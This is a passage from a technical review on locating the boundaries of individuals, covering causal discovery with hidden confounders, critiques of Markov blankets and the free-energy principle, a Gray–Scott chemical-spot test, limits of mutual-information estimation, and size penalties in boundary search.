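LPCMCI is clearly better only in the first test, which suits its assumptions. Allowing for hidden causes also reduces accuracy when there are none. In the linear test without a hidden variable, PCMCI+ found every link and reported no false ones, while LPCMCI found 78% of the links, and 13% of those it reported were false. Ferdous and colleagues present their small comparison as a demonstration of the benchmark, not as a ranking. Reiser's earlier evaluation, *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (2022), found LPCMCI much better than chance but far from optimal. It was weakest on delayed links between variables, the kind that transfer entropy and nC are meant to detect.

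Fesanghary combines the two percentages into a score, F1, which is 1 for a perfect graph. On the nine families that both methods completed, LPCMCI scored 0.355 and PCMCI+ 0.376. LPCMCI scored 0.40 to 0.71 when each hidden cause affected only a few variables, and 0.15 to 0.30 when it affected many. As Fesanghary acknowledges, the scoring puts LPCMCI at a disadvantage because it treats a link with a circle at the cause as a definite claim of causation and gives no credit for a double-headed arrow that correctly identifies a hidden cause.

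Fesanghary's own method, LUCID, first checks whether a few shared patterns account for more of the leftover correlation than expected by chance. If they do, it weakens those patterns before looking for simultaneous links. Otherwise, it retests each link separately. LUCID scored 0.601, and 39% of its reported links were false. In a simulation modelled on the credit-default swaps of 11 banks, adding LUCID to PCMCI+ raised the share of reported links that were real from 5% to 40%.

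Two larger benchmarks vary the severity of the problem. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30 million tests of ten methods under 33 broken assumptions. It creates one kind of hidden cause by simulating a variable and then deleting it from the data. The methods differ in which broken assumptions they can handle, and combining several can make the results more robust. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven methods, none of which explicitly allows for hidden causes. Methods based on deep learning usually did best, but accuracy generally fell as the number of hidden common causes grew.

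False links of this kind tend to make boundaries too wide. An investigator who groups variables by how strongly they are linked could mistake two separate colonies exposed to the same weather for one individual. Recording the suspected cause may help more than using a more sophisticated method. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) describes a different simulation in which every common cause was recorded. In that simulation, PCMCI found 68.5% of the true links, and only 4.5% of the links it reported were false.

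## Do Markov blankets coincide with visible boundaries?

Even a complete graph of causes does not show where an individual ends. One rule is to place the boundary at a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside. If membranes and skins were Markov blankets, this rule would match the boundaries biologists already see.

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, argues that a blanket is "(almost) inevitable" in systems whose parts interact only over short distances, because any influence between distant parts must pass through the parts between them, which form the blanket. His example is the surface of a cell. He excludes candle flames, because gas molecules leave the surface so quickly that no pattern of interactions lasts. He divides a blanket into *sensory* states, which the outside influences but the inside does not, and *active* states, for which the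 reverse is true.

Friston also claims that the inside of anything with a blanket will appear to infer what is happening outside. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) go further in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*. They call blankets necessary for life and suggest that they are "synonymous with existence" in a world where signals depend on location.

### Influence and independence

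Friston infers that the inside and outside are independent given the boundary's present state because they influence each other only through the boundary. This inference can fail. Suppose a boundary bit takes a new random value at every time step, and an inside bit and an outside bit each copy its previous value. The inside and outside never affect each other, and only the boundary influences them. But the two copies always match, and the boundary's present value is unrelated to them. I(inside; outside | boundary) is therefore 1 bit, the maximum, so conditioning on the boundary's present value removes none of the dependence between inside and outside.

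Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that a system can follow Friston's scheme of permitted influences without its inside and outside being independent given the boundary, and that they can be independent in a system that breaks the scheme. Their first example is a linear model in continuous time, with one external, one internal and two boundary variables, one sensory and one active. Each permitted influence has a strength of −2/3, and the forbidden ones are absent. Given both boundary variables, the inside and outside still have a correlation of 0.15, or 0.017 bits of mutual information. In the second example, the permitted influences have a strength of −0.5 and the forbidden ones about −0.08. The effects cancel exactly, so the inside and outside are independent given the boundary even though they affect each other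 directly.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how common such failures are in linear systems with weak influences. To a first approximation, the blanket exists whenever the inside and outside have no direct influence on each other. The next approximation leaves a dependence proportional to

C_ys C_xsᵀ + C_ya C_xaᵀ

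where C_ys is the effect of the sensory states s on the outside y, C_xa is the effect of the active states a on the inside x, and so on. Each term multiplies a boundary variable's effect on one side by its effect on the other, so the leak has the same source as in the example with three bits. It disappears at this order if each boundary variable drives only one side. With stronger influences, however, the blanket generally fails unless the influences are perfectly symmetric or happen to cancel.

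Exact blankets are therefore rare in these models, but the leftover correlation can be very small. With one sensory variable, one active variable and influences of strength 0.1, the formula gives a leftover correlation of about 0.005.

### Three ways to save the blanket

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) responded that the principle covers only blankets that arise because most variables do not influence one another directly. They acknowledged that early versions did not make this explicit. They also restricted *solenoidal* flow, the part of a system's motion that circulates among equally probable states. Biehl and colleagues showed that under one version of this restriction, the sensory states can't directly influence the inside and the active states can't directly influence the outside. The variables then form a chain, and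 the names "sensory" and "active" no longer fit them well.

In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) replied to Aguilera and colleagues by proposing a condition that may hold more often. If the circulating flow between two variables depends on no other variables, a lack of direct influence between them is a better guide to their independence. Heins and Da Costa expect spatial systems with short-range interactions to tend to meet this condition. This supports Friston's original intuition better for cells and chemical mixtures than for networks with long-range links, such as brains or societies.

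Another response is to accept approximate blankets. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that the free energy principle cannot describe systems without blankets, and that some interesting systems have none. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) rejects the second premise, arguing that as the number of variables grows, essentially all systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense". These include "soft" blankets, which only partly seal off the inside, and the paper suggests that even candle flames may have them. This protects the principle but makes blankets less useful for finding individuals, because having a blanket does not distinguish a cell from a flame if both have one.

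The third response is to include more than the boundary's present state. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) describes blankets over generalised states, which include motion. A path-based blanket conditions on the boundary's whole history. This works in the three-bit example because the boundary's previous value determines both copies. It also works whenever three conditions hold: the starting states are independent given the starting boundary, each variable has its own independent noise, and no boundary variable responds directly to both sides. The probability of a complete history is then a product of one-step probabilities, and no factor contains both the inside and the outside.

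### Colliders

A variable that responds to two others is a *collider*, and conditioning on it can make those two dependent. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm that both movement and power surges can set off. Suppose each happens on 1% of nights, independently, and either one always triggers the alarm. On a night when the alarm rings, the chance that there was a surge is about 50%. If the owner then learns that something moved, the chance drops back to 1%. Once the owner knows that the alarm rang, evidence for one cause becomes evidence against the other.

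A Markov blanket has to include the other causes of anything that the inside affects. Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to show that the resulting boundary can be odd. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick, and either a command from the patient's brain or a doctor's hammer can activate them. If we treat the command as the inside, its blanket contains the spinal neurons and therefore also the hammer, which few people would count as part of the patient's boundary.

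The blanket also depends on the model's level of detail. The hammer strikes a tendon, which activates the neurons. If the investigator adds the tendon to the model, it replaces the hammer in the blanket, although nothing about the patient has changed.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the literature confuses *Pearl blankets*, which are sets of variables in a statistical model, with *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be physical boundaries between organisms and their worlds. Friston had to make several choices to identify a boundary in his own simulation of interacting particles. He chose the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, then traced their blanket. He counted only electrochemical influences, although the particles also exerted mechanical forces on one another. The blanket particles formed a ring around the inside, which Bruineberg and colleagues find unsurprising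 in a dense mixture with short-range forces.

A blanket may still match a real boundary, but their objection shows that the match needs an argument from outside the mathematics. Some work that uses the free-energy principle seems to agree. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (2020) describes a blanket as something "we use to stipulatively individuate a system". In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) keep blankets as modelling tools but argue that free-energy methods cannot by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries.

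### A test on chemical spots

Raja and colleagues also warned that anyone can impose a blanket on almost any system after the fact and then describe the system's behaviour as inference. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) therefore chose one blanket for the main test and kept it even when another variable did better.

The Gray–Scott model simulates two chemicals, a substrate and an activator, that react and diffuse across a surface. The substrate enters at a steady rate. The activator converts substrate into more of itself and gradually decays. Under some conditions the activator collects in spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. The spots have no membranes, but their edges are easy to see.

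Pearson defined the inside as the average activator concentration in a spot's core, and the outside as the average in a ring just beyond its edge. The blanket was the *flux*, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the edge. The main run produced 96,315 observations of spots in 500 snapshots. The table gives the mutual information between inside and outside, averaged over 20 random samples of 8,000 observations.

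| What is known about the boundary | Inside–outside dependence, in nats | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 | Up 73% |
| Concentration of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 | Down 19% |

Conditioning on a blanket should bring the dependence between inside and outside close to 0, but conditioning on flux raised it in all 20 samples. Pearson estimated these values with a nearest-neighbour method, which becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows. He checked the method on artificial data with known answers. When the flux did screen the inside from the outside, the method falsely detected dependence at about the expected rate.

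Conditioning on the flux raises the dependence between the inside and outside concentrations because the flux is a collider, meaning that both concentrations affect it. The flux depends on the difference between them, so for a given flux, a higher inside concentration tends to go with a higher outside concentration. Suppose the two concentrations are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the flux is their difference plus independent normal noise of the same variance. Conditioning on the flux then gives them a correlation of 0.5, or 0.144 nats of mutual information. Conditioning on the concentration at the edge lowers the dependence, as this explanation predicts, because that concentration is a state of the boundary rather than a difference across it.

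A linear test would have made flux look better at screening the inside from the outside. The correlation between inside and outside was −0.240, and it weakened to −0.190 after Pearson adjusted for flux. In three further ensembles, with 2,500 runs and between 288,286 and 566,689 observations each, the adjusted correlations were −0.182 to −0.189, so flux appeared to remove 38% to 40% of the shared variance. Some of this reduction may not be screening, because conditioning on a difference pushes a correlation upwards and would partly cancel a negative one.

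None of the other explanations Pearson considered, including crowding, the age and size of spots, and differences between family lines, accounted for the failure. When he repeated the test with another way of outlining spots, conditioning on flux raised the dependence from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The dependence fell only in a group of touching spots that he had to separate, from 0.039 to 0.017 nats.

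### The empty disks

A thicker boundary might screen off the inside of a spot from the outside even if the edge does not. Pearson first added the substrate concentration in several rings outside each spot, which reduced the dependence between inside and outside from 0.134 to 0.001 nats. But those rings lay within the region he had used as the outside, so he was conditioning on most of the variable he was trying to screen off. Even conditioning on a noisy copy of the outside reduced the dependence nearly as much.

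He then placed a band around each spot and measured the outside only beyond that band. He conditioned on the flux and on average concentrations within the band. As a control, he did the same for disks of similar size where there was no spot. Spots have a radius of about 21 pixels. Negative values in the table are estimation noise.

| Width of the band, in pixels | None (flux only) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
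|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots, in nats | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Dependence for empty disks, in nats | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

A band about one radius thick screens a spot almost completely, but a band of 16 pixels is enough to screen an empty disk too. Without this control, the band around the spot would look like a blanket wider than the visible edge. Pearson concludes that the screening is a property of the chemical field, in which influence spreads by diffusion and fades with distance. A search for individuals that looked for screening bands would find them everywhere, including in the gaps between spots.

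The spots' dependence on their surroundings extends about 8 pixels further than the disks' does. This difference is better evidence than the screening that there is something special about a spot, though Pearson tested the disks on only one sample of 8,000. Widening the band also moves the outside region further away, where the dependence may be weaker anyway, so the band may not account for the whole drop.

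The result depends on which variables describe the edge. With the same spots and the same definitions of inside and outside, one description of the edge raises the dependence by 73% and another lowers it by 19%. Both descriptions reduce the edge to two numbers, and a fuller one might do better or worse. Averaging over the inside and outside, like any coarse-graining of the variables being compared, cannot explain the positive results for flux and edge concentration, as long as the outlines of the spots do not themselves depend on the concentrations. Averaging could explain the near-zero results for thick bands, because detailed patterns inside and outside can be related even when their averages are not.

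Pearson lists further limits. He compared inside and outside at a single instant, but a blanket may depend on history, so the result is not evidence against path-based blankets. His simulation is deterministic, whereas Friston's theory assumes random fluctuations. The outlines of the spots depend on the concentrations, which could itself create some dependence between inside and outside. The results cover one model at one setting, and Pearson did not search all possible partitions, so he claims only that a thin blanket at the edge fails.

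### Does the inside infer the outside?

Friston's further claim relies on a quantity called *variational free energy*:

F = −log p(b) + D(q ‖ p(y | b))

Here b is the state of the blanket, y is the state of the outside, and q is a "belief" about the outside that the inside supposedly encodes. The first term measures how surprising the blanket's state is. The second, which is never negative, measures how far q is from the correct probabilities of y given b. If the inside changes in a way that reduces F, it will appear to be improving its beliefs.

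Biehl and colleagues show that the original proof fails. Even when the equations of motion take the required form, the belief can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities. Their proofs do not cover newer versions, which base the belief on the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. But that state depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear why the inside rather than the blanket should count as holding the belief.

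Aguilera and colleagues raise a different problem. The theory describes the average direction in which a system moves from a given blanket state, which need not match how its average state changes over time. In their weakly coupled linear systems that meet the theory's other requirements, the first is 0 to a first approximation, but the second is not. In later versions of the theory, the claim is only that systems appear to perform inference on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, which reveals little about what any one animal will do.

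Pearson also calculated a free energy for the spots, treating the outside as the hidden state and the flux as the observation. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might hope for a living thing. But it closely tracked a simple measure of how far a spot's profile differs from the average profile, with a correlation of 0.934. The model's equations contain no beliefs, and the free energy could be calculated whether or not a spot inferred anything, so its rise and fall are not evidence of inference.

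According to Pearson, the 2023 version of Friston's theory requires two things besides screening. The whole system, about two million variables in this simulation, must have a stable distribution, and a smooth map must connect the expected state of the inside to the expected state of the outside. Pearson did not test for such a map. The thick band does screen the averages he measured, but the case for inference there would depend on finding the map.

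## How much data does an information measure need?

Most of the values so far were calculated from known probabilities. In practice an investigator has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, which may be too small even if every other choice was right.

The simplest method, the *plug-in* estimator, counts how often each combination of states occurs and puts the observed frequencies into the formula. When the variables are independent, the result is too high on average. *Spatial-Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry* (2026) gives an example in which 18% of cells test positive for a protein, whatever their distance from a tissue boundary. A sample might show 15%, 21%, 17% and 20% in successive distance bands. These chance differences make the plug-in estimate positive, although distance and protein share no information.

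### The bias from counting

For two independent variables with K and L states and N independent samples, the average error is approximately

(K − 1)(L − 1) / 2N nats

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the bias in estimated mutual information from an older result about entropy. The plug-in entropy of a variable with K states, estimated from N samples, is too low by about (K − 1)/2N, because a finite sample looks less varied than its source. Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). If X has K states and Y has L, the pair has KL states, so its entropy is underestimated the most, and subtracting it makes the mutual information too high.

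The number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. The table shows the bias in the mutual information estimated from ten million samples of two groups of fair coins. All the coins are independent, so the true mutual information is 0 in every row.

| Coins in each group | Joint states | Bias from the formula, in nats | Actual average estimate, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 million | 0.05 | 0.05 |
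| 11 | 4.2 million | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 13 | 67.1 million | 3.35 | 2.00 |

Adding a coin to each group doubles both K and L, which roughly quadruples the bias. The formula is a first approximation and fails once the joint states far outnumber the samples, as in the last row.

Repeating the measurement would not reveal the bias, because repeated samples would give nearly the same wrong value. Bâ connects the bias to the chi-square distribution, which statisticians use in tests of independence. The same connection gives a standard deviation between samples of about 0.00007 nats with ten coins per group.

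The two groups could also be the same ten units at successive moments, in which case their mutual information is A\*. With 10,000 pairs of successive states instead of ten million, the plug-in estimate of A\* for ten coins tossed again at every step is about 4.6 nats, out of a possible 6.9. A system with no memory would therefore appear to carry forward two thirds of the maximum information. Ten binary units is also a tiny system compared with a brain or a neural network.

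Conditioning on a third variable increases the bias because it divides the sample among that variable's states. If there are M states, the bias is about M times as large. For a system of five coins and an environment of five coins, a million samples give a bias of 0.0005 nats for A\* and 0.015 nats for A. Too little data therefore biases the estimates towards the profile that Krakauer and colleagues associate with colonies, in which A exceeds A\*.

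One remedy is to subtract the expected bias. Bâ proves that for large samples this does not increase the scatter. But *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) points out that (K − 1)(L − 1) is the right number only if every combination of states occurs in the data. Missing combinations may be impossible or merely rare, and the counts alone do not show which.

### Shuffling

Shuffling requires no formula. The investigator keeps all the values of X and Y but pairs them at random, which destroys any real dependence and leaves each variable's frequencies unchanged. Repeating this many times shows what estimates to expect from unrelated variables with those frequencies. If the original estimate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the investigator can report a dependence with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. That rate applies to a single comparison, so testing many partitions requires a stricter threshold.

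In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) used shuffled text as a control. They estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. After shuffling, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the shuffled values also give an idea of the estimator's error.

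Shuffling the individual time points in one long record can give misleading results, because it also destroys each variable's dependence on its own past. Two unrelated quantities that both change slowly may drift together for long stretches by chance, and the shuffled versions will not reproduce that drift. If there are many separate runs, as in the ecosystem simulations of Rajpal and colleagues, the investigator can shuffle whole runs instead.

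### Three kinds of estimator

Counting how often each value occurs does not work directly on continuous measurements, because exact values hardly ever repeat. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compare three families of methods that do not rely on such counts.

*Nearest-neighbour* estimators use distances between data points. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each point, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, counting two points as close only if they are close in both X and Y. It then counts the points within that distance in X alone and in Y alone. If X and Y are strongly related, points that are close in one are usually close in the other, so these counts are small and the estimate is high. The counts cannot fall below a minimum set by k, which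 limits the estimate to roughly ln N. For k = 1 and 10,000 samples, the limit is 8.8 nats.

The estimate goes wrong well before it reaches the ceiling. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, studied a normally distributed signal and a noisy copy of it. As the noise shrinks, the true information I rises, and the noise eventually becomes narrower than the gaps between neighbouring data points. They prove that the error depends on N × e^(−I), where N is the sample size and I is in nats. If the sample grows only fast enough to keep this quantity constant, the random scatter disappears but a fixed bias remains. Each further nat of information requires 2.7 times as much data just to keep the bias from growing.

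*Variational* estimators train a neural network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The better it can do so, the more information the variables must share. One such method, MINE, trains a scoring function T to maximise

average of T over real pairs − ln (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

This estimate is never higher than the true mutual information if the averages are exact. But very rare pairs with high scores can dominate the second average, and a finite sample may contain none of them. Another method, InfoNCE, trains the network to pick the real partner from a set of candidates. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates.

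*Generative* estimators learn the distributions themselves. MINDE, for example, trains a network to remove artificial noise from X, with and without access to Y, and calculates the mutual information from the difference. Estimates from these methods have no built-in upper limit, but they can be far too high when there is little data. The methods also have to learn everything about X and Y, including details irrelevant to how the two are related.

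### What a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the returned bound will be no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million samples this is about 33 nats, even if the true value is a thousand. A perfect memory of 100 random bits has an A\* of 69 nats, so a million samples would not be enough to certify even half of it without assumptions about the distribution.

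The proof uses the birthday problem. A million samples with no repeated value could come from a source with infinitely many possible values, or from a list of 150 trillion equally likely values, which would produce no repeats more than 99% of the time. The list's entropy is only about 33 nats. A method that has to be right about the list cannot report more than that for either source, because it cannot tell them apart. The same limit applies to mutual information, which is never greater than the entropy of either variable. It also applies to continuous variables, because their mutual information is the highest value obtainable by sorting them into bins.

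The limit is tighter for methods that treat mutual information as the divergence between two arbitrary distributions, in this case those of real and shuffled pairs. If each shuffled pair has a 1 in N chance of being replaced with a real one, the divergence is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of samples of size N will contain no replacements, and these can't be distinguished from samples drawn without the change. A guaranteed lower bound therefore cannot exceed ln N, or about 14 nats for a million samples. McAllester and Stratos prove this for a method that already knows the distribution of real pairs exactly. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, state it for methods that have to sample both distributions, and conclude that the sample size must be exponential in the mutual information.

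Both results concern guarantees that hold for *every* distribution, so an investigator can avoid these limits by making assumptions about the distribution. One assumption is that the variables have few states compared with the number of samples. Another is that they are normally distributed, in which case correlations determine the mutual information. For two groups of ten independent normal variables and ten million samples, the bias is then about 0.000005 nats, ten thousand times smaller than for the ten coins. Rajpal and colleagues used an estimator of this type, which let them study groups of up to 15 species with 10,000 runs.

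A wrong assumption about the data's distribution can hide a dependence completely. Suppose X and Y are each a separate random fluctuation around zero, multiplied by a shared factor that varies over time, so that both tend to be large in magnitude at the same times. X and Y are dependent, but their correlation is 0, so an estimate of their mutual information that assumes normal data will tend towards 0 as the sample grows.

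An investigator can also give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one model that predicts X alone and another that predicts X from Y, then subtracting the second model's average error from the first's. In a test with 128 pairs of correlated normal variables and a true value of 106 nats, this method gave 104 nats, while the highest of six variational estimates was 62. They had tuned every estimator using the true value, so these results are best cases. In a real application, the result could be too high or too low, and the investigator couldn't tell which from the result itself.

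### A benchmark with known answers

Foresti and colleagues tested seven estimators on data with known mutual information. They started from simple distributions whose value is known and applied reversible transformations to each variable, which change the data but not the mutual information. They also paired real images that share a property, such as the digit they show or their brightness, so that the shared property determines their mutual information.

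The table gives estimates averaged over ten runs for correlated normal variables, with 100,000 samples. Each added pair of variables contributes 2 nats. WKL is another nearest-neighbour method, and MINDE-C is one of two versions of MINDE.

| Pairs of variables | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True value, in nats** | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| KSG | 2.00 | 7.38 | 8.14 | 4.95 |
| WKL | 2.00 | 8.23 | 24.98 | 60.73 |
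| MINE | 1.98 | 6.66 | 9.81 | 9.51 |
| InfoNCE | 1.80 | 5.95 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| MINDE-C | 1.97 | 7.81 | 31.00 | 99.58 |

All five estimators work reasonably well for a single pair. Most level off at higher values, and KSG's estimate is lower for 64 pairs than for 4. InfoNCE stops at 6.24 nats, the logarithm of 512. WKL seems to do better than KSG, but its estimates for 16 pairs averaged 25 nats with a standard deviation of about 30.

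MINDE-C appears to be the most accurate method with large samples, but it greatly overestimates with small ones. For four pairs with a true value of 8 nats, it gave an average estimate of 360 nats with 100 samples. The estimate was 29 nats with 1,000 samples and 8.1 with 10,000. Over the same range of sample sizes, KSG's estimate rose from 3.4 to 6.6 nats, and MINE's stayed between 6.2 and 6.8. MINDE-C's estimate of 100 nats for 64 pairs does not contradict the limits on certification, because a method that can give 360 nats when the true value is 8 does not provide a lower bound.

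High mutual information is hard to estimate even with few variables. With 10,000 samples of at most three pairs of normal variables, the average errors of the seven estimators were at most 0.07 nats when the true value was 0, and 1.9 to 4.6 nats when it was 10. Foresti and colleagues argue that any method that assumes nothing about the distribution needs a sample size that grows exponentially with the information. In their example, X is a random number between 0 and 1, and Y records which of n equal intervals contains it. The mutual information is ln n, and it takes at least n samples to see every interval once. For generative methods, they find that the difficulty depends on the information *per variable*, which explains how MINDE-C could do so well when 128 nats were spread over 64 pairs.

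Part of the difficulty is numerical. Two normal variables with correlation ρ share −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats of information, so when ρ is close to 1, a tiny error in ρ causes a large error in the result. A correlation of 0.999999, which is about as close to 1 as standard single-precision arithmetic can reliably represent, gives only 6.56 nats.

The ranking of the estimators changed with the type of data. For photographs that a neural network had compressed to 16 numbers each, KSG and MINE were within 0.02 nats of the true value. The other version of MINDE was off by 4 nats when the photographs were unrelated. With 512 numbers per photograph, MINE was still accurate to 0.05 nats, but both nearest-neighbour methods exceeded the time limit and both versions of MINDE failed numerically. On uncompressed images of handwritten digits paired by brightness, where the true value was 5 nats, MINE was off by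 2.3 nats and MINDE-C by 0.9. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case, and they recommend compressing the data first, even for neural methods.

Another of their results weakens the claim that information measures do not depend on how an investigator labels the states, because the claim holds for the exact value but not for estimates from a finite sample. Replacing each normal variable by its rank on a scale from 0 to 1 is a one-to-one relabelling, so the true value for 64 pairs is still 128 nats, but the MINDE-C estimate fell from 100 to 50 nats.

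### Testing for a boundary

A Markov blanket requires I(inside; outside | boundary) = 0, so finding one involves testing for conditional independence. The null hypothesis is that the blanket exists, and the test reports a leak if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under that hypothesis. The test should rarely report a leak when the blanket exists, and it should detect most real leaks.

No test can both limit false alarms and reliably detect leaks from a blanket for all continuous variables. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution with an exact blanket, then it also detects any leak at most 5% of the time, however large the leak or the sample. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a leak at random 5%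 of the time. This limit doesn't apply to tests of plain independence, where shuffling always controls the false-alarm rate and a test can still detect real dependence.

The proof works by encoding the inside in the far decimal places of the boundary. Suppose there is a leak, and in one observation the boundary is 0.417 and the inside is 0.83. In a second world, the boundary is 0.4170000000083 instead, and every other observation is changed in the same way. Anyone who knows this boundary exactly also knows the inside, so the inside adds nothing to a prediction of the outside, and the blanket is real. But the data are almost identical to those from the first world, so a test that rarely raises a false alarm in the second world must also rarely report a leak in the first. Shah and Peters add a little noise to keep the distributions continuous, and they need a more careful argument for complicated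 tests.

To conclude that a boundary leaks, an investigator therefore has to assume that nothing of this kind is happening, for example by assuming that the outside depends smoothly on the boundary. This assumption about the system is easy to accept for a cell membrane, but it cannot be derived from the data.

Declaring that a boundary is *present* is harder, because a test that finds no leak may be too weak to detect one. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that tests lose power as the number of conditioning variables grows. A thicker boundary, which has more variables to condition on, can therefore seem to screen better only because the test has become weaker. In methods that build causal graphs from such tests, a falsely detected dependence adds a link that does not exist, while a missed one deletes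 a real link and can lead to wrong arrows elsewhere.

The theorem has exceptions. If the boundary has only a few possible states, an investigator can shuffle the data separately within each state. This becomes impractical as the boundary grows, because a boundary of 20 binary units has about a million states and most samples would have no other sample in the same state to swap with. Testing is also possible if the investigator already knows how the inside depends on the boundary, which may be the case in a simulation.

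For other cases, Shah and Peters propose a test based on prediction errors. The investigator predicts both the inside and the outside from the boundary, then multiplies the two errors for each observation. If the products do not average to about 0, there is a leak. For large samples, the false-alarm rate is approximately correct if, among other conditions, the predictions approach the best possible ones quickly enough, for example if the mean squared difference between each prediction and the best possible one shrinks faster than 1/√N. This replaces an assumption about the whole distribution with one about the quality of two predictions, which is easier to judge. The test misses leaks whose positive and negative products cancel out, which can happen if the outside responds to the size of a disturbance inside but not to its direction.

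### What coarse summaries can prove

Reducing the inside and outside to coarse summaries makes estimation much easier. By the data-processing inequality, the summaries never share more information than the full variables do. If an investigator sorts each into ten bins, chosen before looking at the data, the plug-in bias with 10,000 samples is only 0.004 nats, and shuffling can show whether the remaining dependence is real. If it is, the full variables must be dependent too, and any valid lower bound on the information the summaries share also holds for the full variables. An investigator can therefore show that A\* is above 0 without estimating the full distribution.

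For conditional measures, the guarantee holds only if the conditioning variable stays complete. Suppose a boundary has four equally likely states, and the inside and the outside each copy it. Given the boundary, the inside and outside share no information. If the investigator merges the four states into two pairs, they share 1 bit given the merged boundary, even though no information leaks past the actual boundary.

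The inside and outside can share a lot of information even when their summaries share almost none. For example, suppose the inside consists of two independent, normally distributed quantities u and v with equal variance, and the outside consists of u and −v. Each side fully determines the other, but their averages, (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2, are independent.

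## Can the best boundary be found by search?

An investigator could search for the best boundary by calculating a measure for every candidate system and choosing the system with the highest score. With A\* and A, this search always selects the system that includes everything, even if the measures are estimated perfectly.

Suppose a system S takes in some variables D from its environment and leaves the rest, E′, outside. The chain rule gives

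A\*(S with D) = A\*(S) + I(Dₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Sₙ₊₁) + I(Sₙ₊₁, Dₙ₊₁; Dₙ | Sₙ)

A(S with D) = A(S) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Dₙ | E′ₙ) + I(Dₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Dₙ | E′ₙ, Sₙ₊₁)

Information terms of this kind are never negative, so neither A\* nor A can fall as the system grows. The environmental measure, nC, can rise or fall during this growth, but it is 0 once no environment remains. The whole world therefore has the highest A\* and A, and the lowest nC.

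The rule of thumb that the system should be enlarged only while the measure improves excludes some variables, such as a freshly tossed coin that affects nothing. But it would include a pebble in the same system as a nearby bacterium, because the pebble's position predicts its own next position. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that their measures cannot locate precise boundaries without a penalty on system size. They do not propose a particular penalty because they aim to offer different "windows" on individuality, not to find the best partition.

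### Charging for size

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount c for each variable, so a system of N variables scores A\* − cN. Suppose the world consists of 100 independent bits that never change. Each bit adds 1 bit to A\*, so a system of N bits scores N(1 − c). If c is below 1, the best system contains all 100 bits. If c is above 1, the best system is empty, and if c is exactly 1, every system scores 0. So no value of c makes the search identify the 100 bits as separate individuals.

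The same thing happens with more complicated individuals. If two systems are independent, their A\* values add, as do their penalties, so whenever each is worth including by itself, the two together score higher than either. Two bacteria on different continents would then count as one individual. Raising c can prevent this only by making at least one of them not worth including.

A penalty that rises faster than size doesn't help either. With a penalty of 0.05N², the score for N permanent bits is N − 0.05N², which is highest at N = 10. This size is set by the choice of penalty, not by the world. The search could also return any ten of the permanent bits, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them.

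Dividing A\* by the number of variables works better. For independent variables the result is the average of their separate A\* values, so a group can score higher than its best member only if its members help to predict one another. With this correction, Rajpal and colleagues found the highest scores for groups of five or six species at mutation rates up to 0.03. When they gave every interaction between species the same strength, they saw no organisation beyond pairs, which supports their reading of the score. However, dividing by size penalises duplication. A permanent bit scores 1, but the bit and an exact copy of it together score 0.5. This is awkward for a theory of organisms, since nearly every cell in a body carries the same genome.

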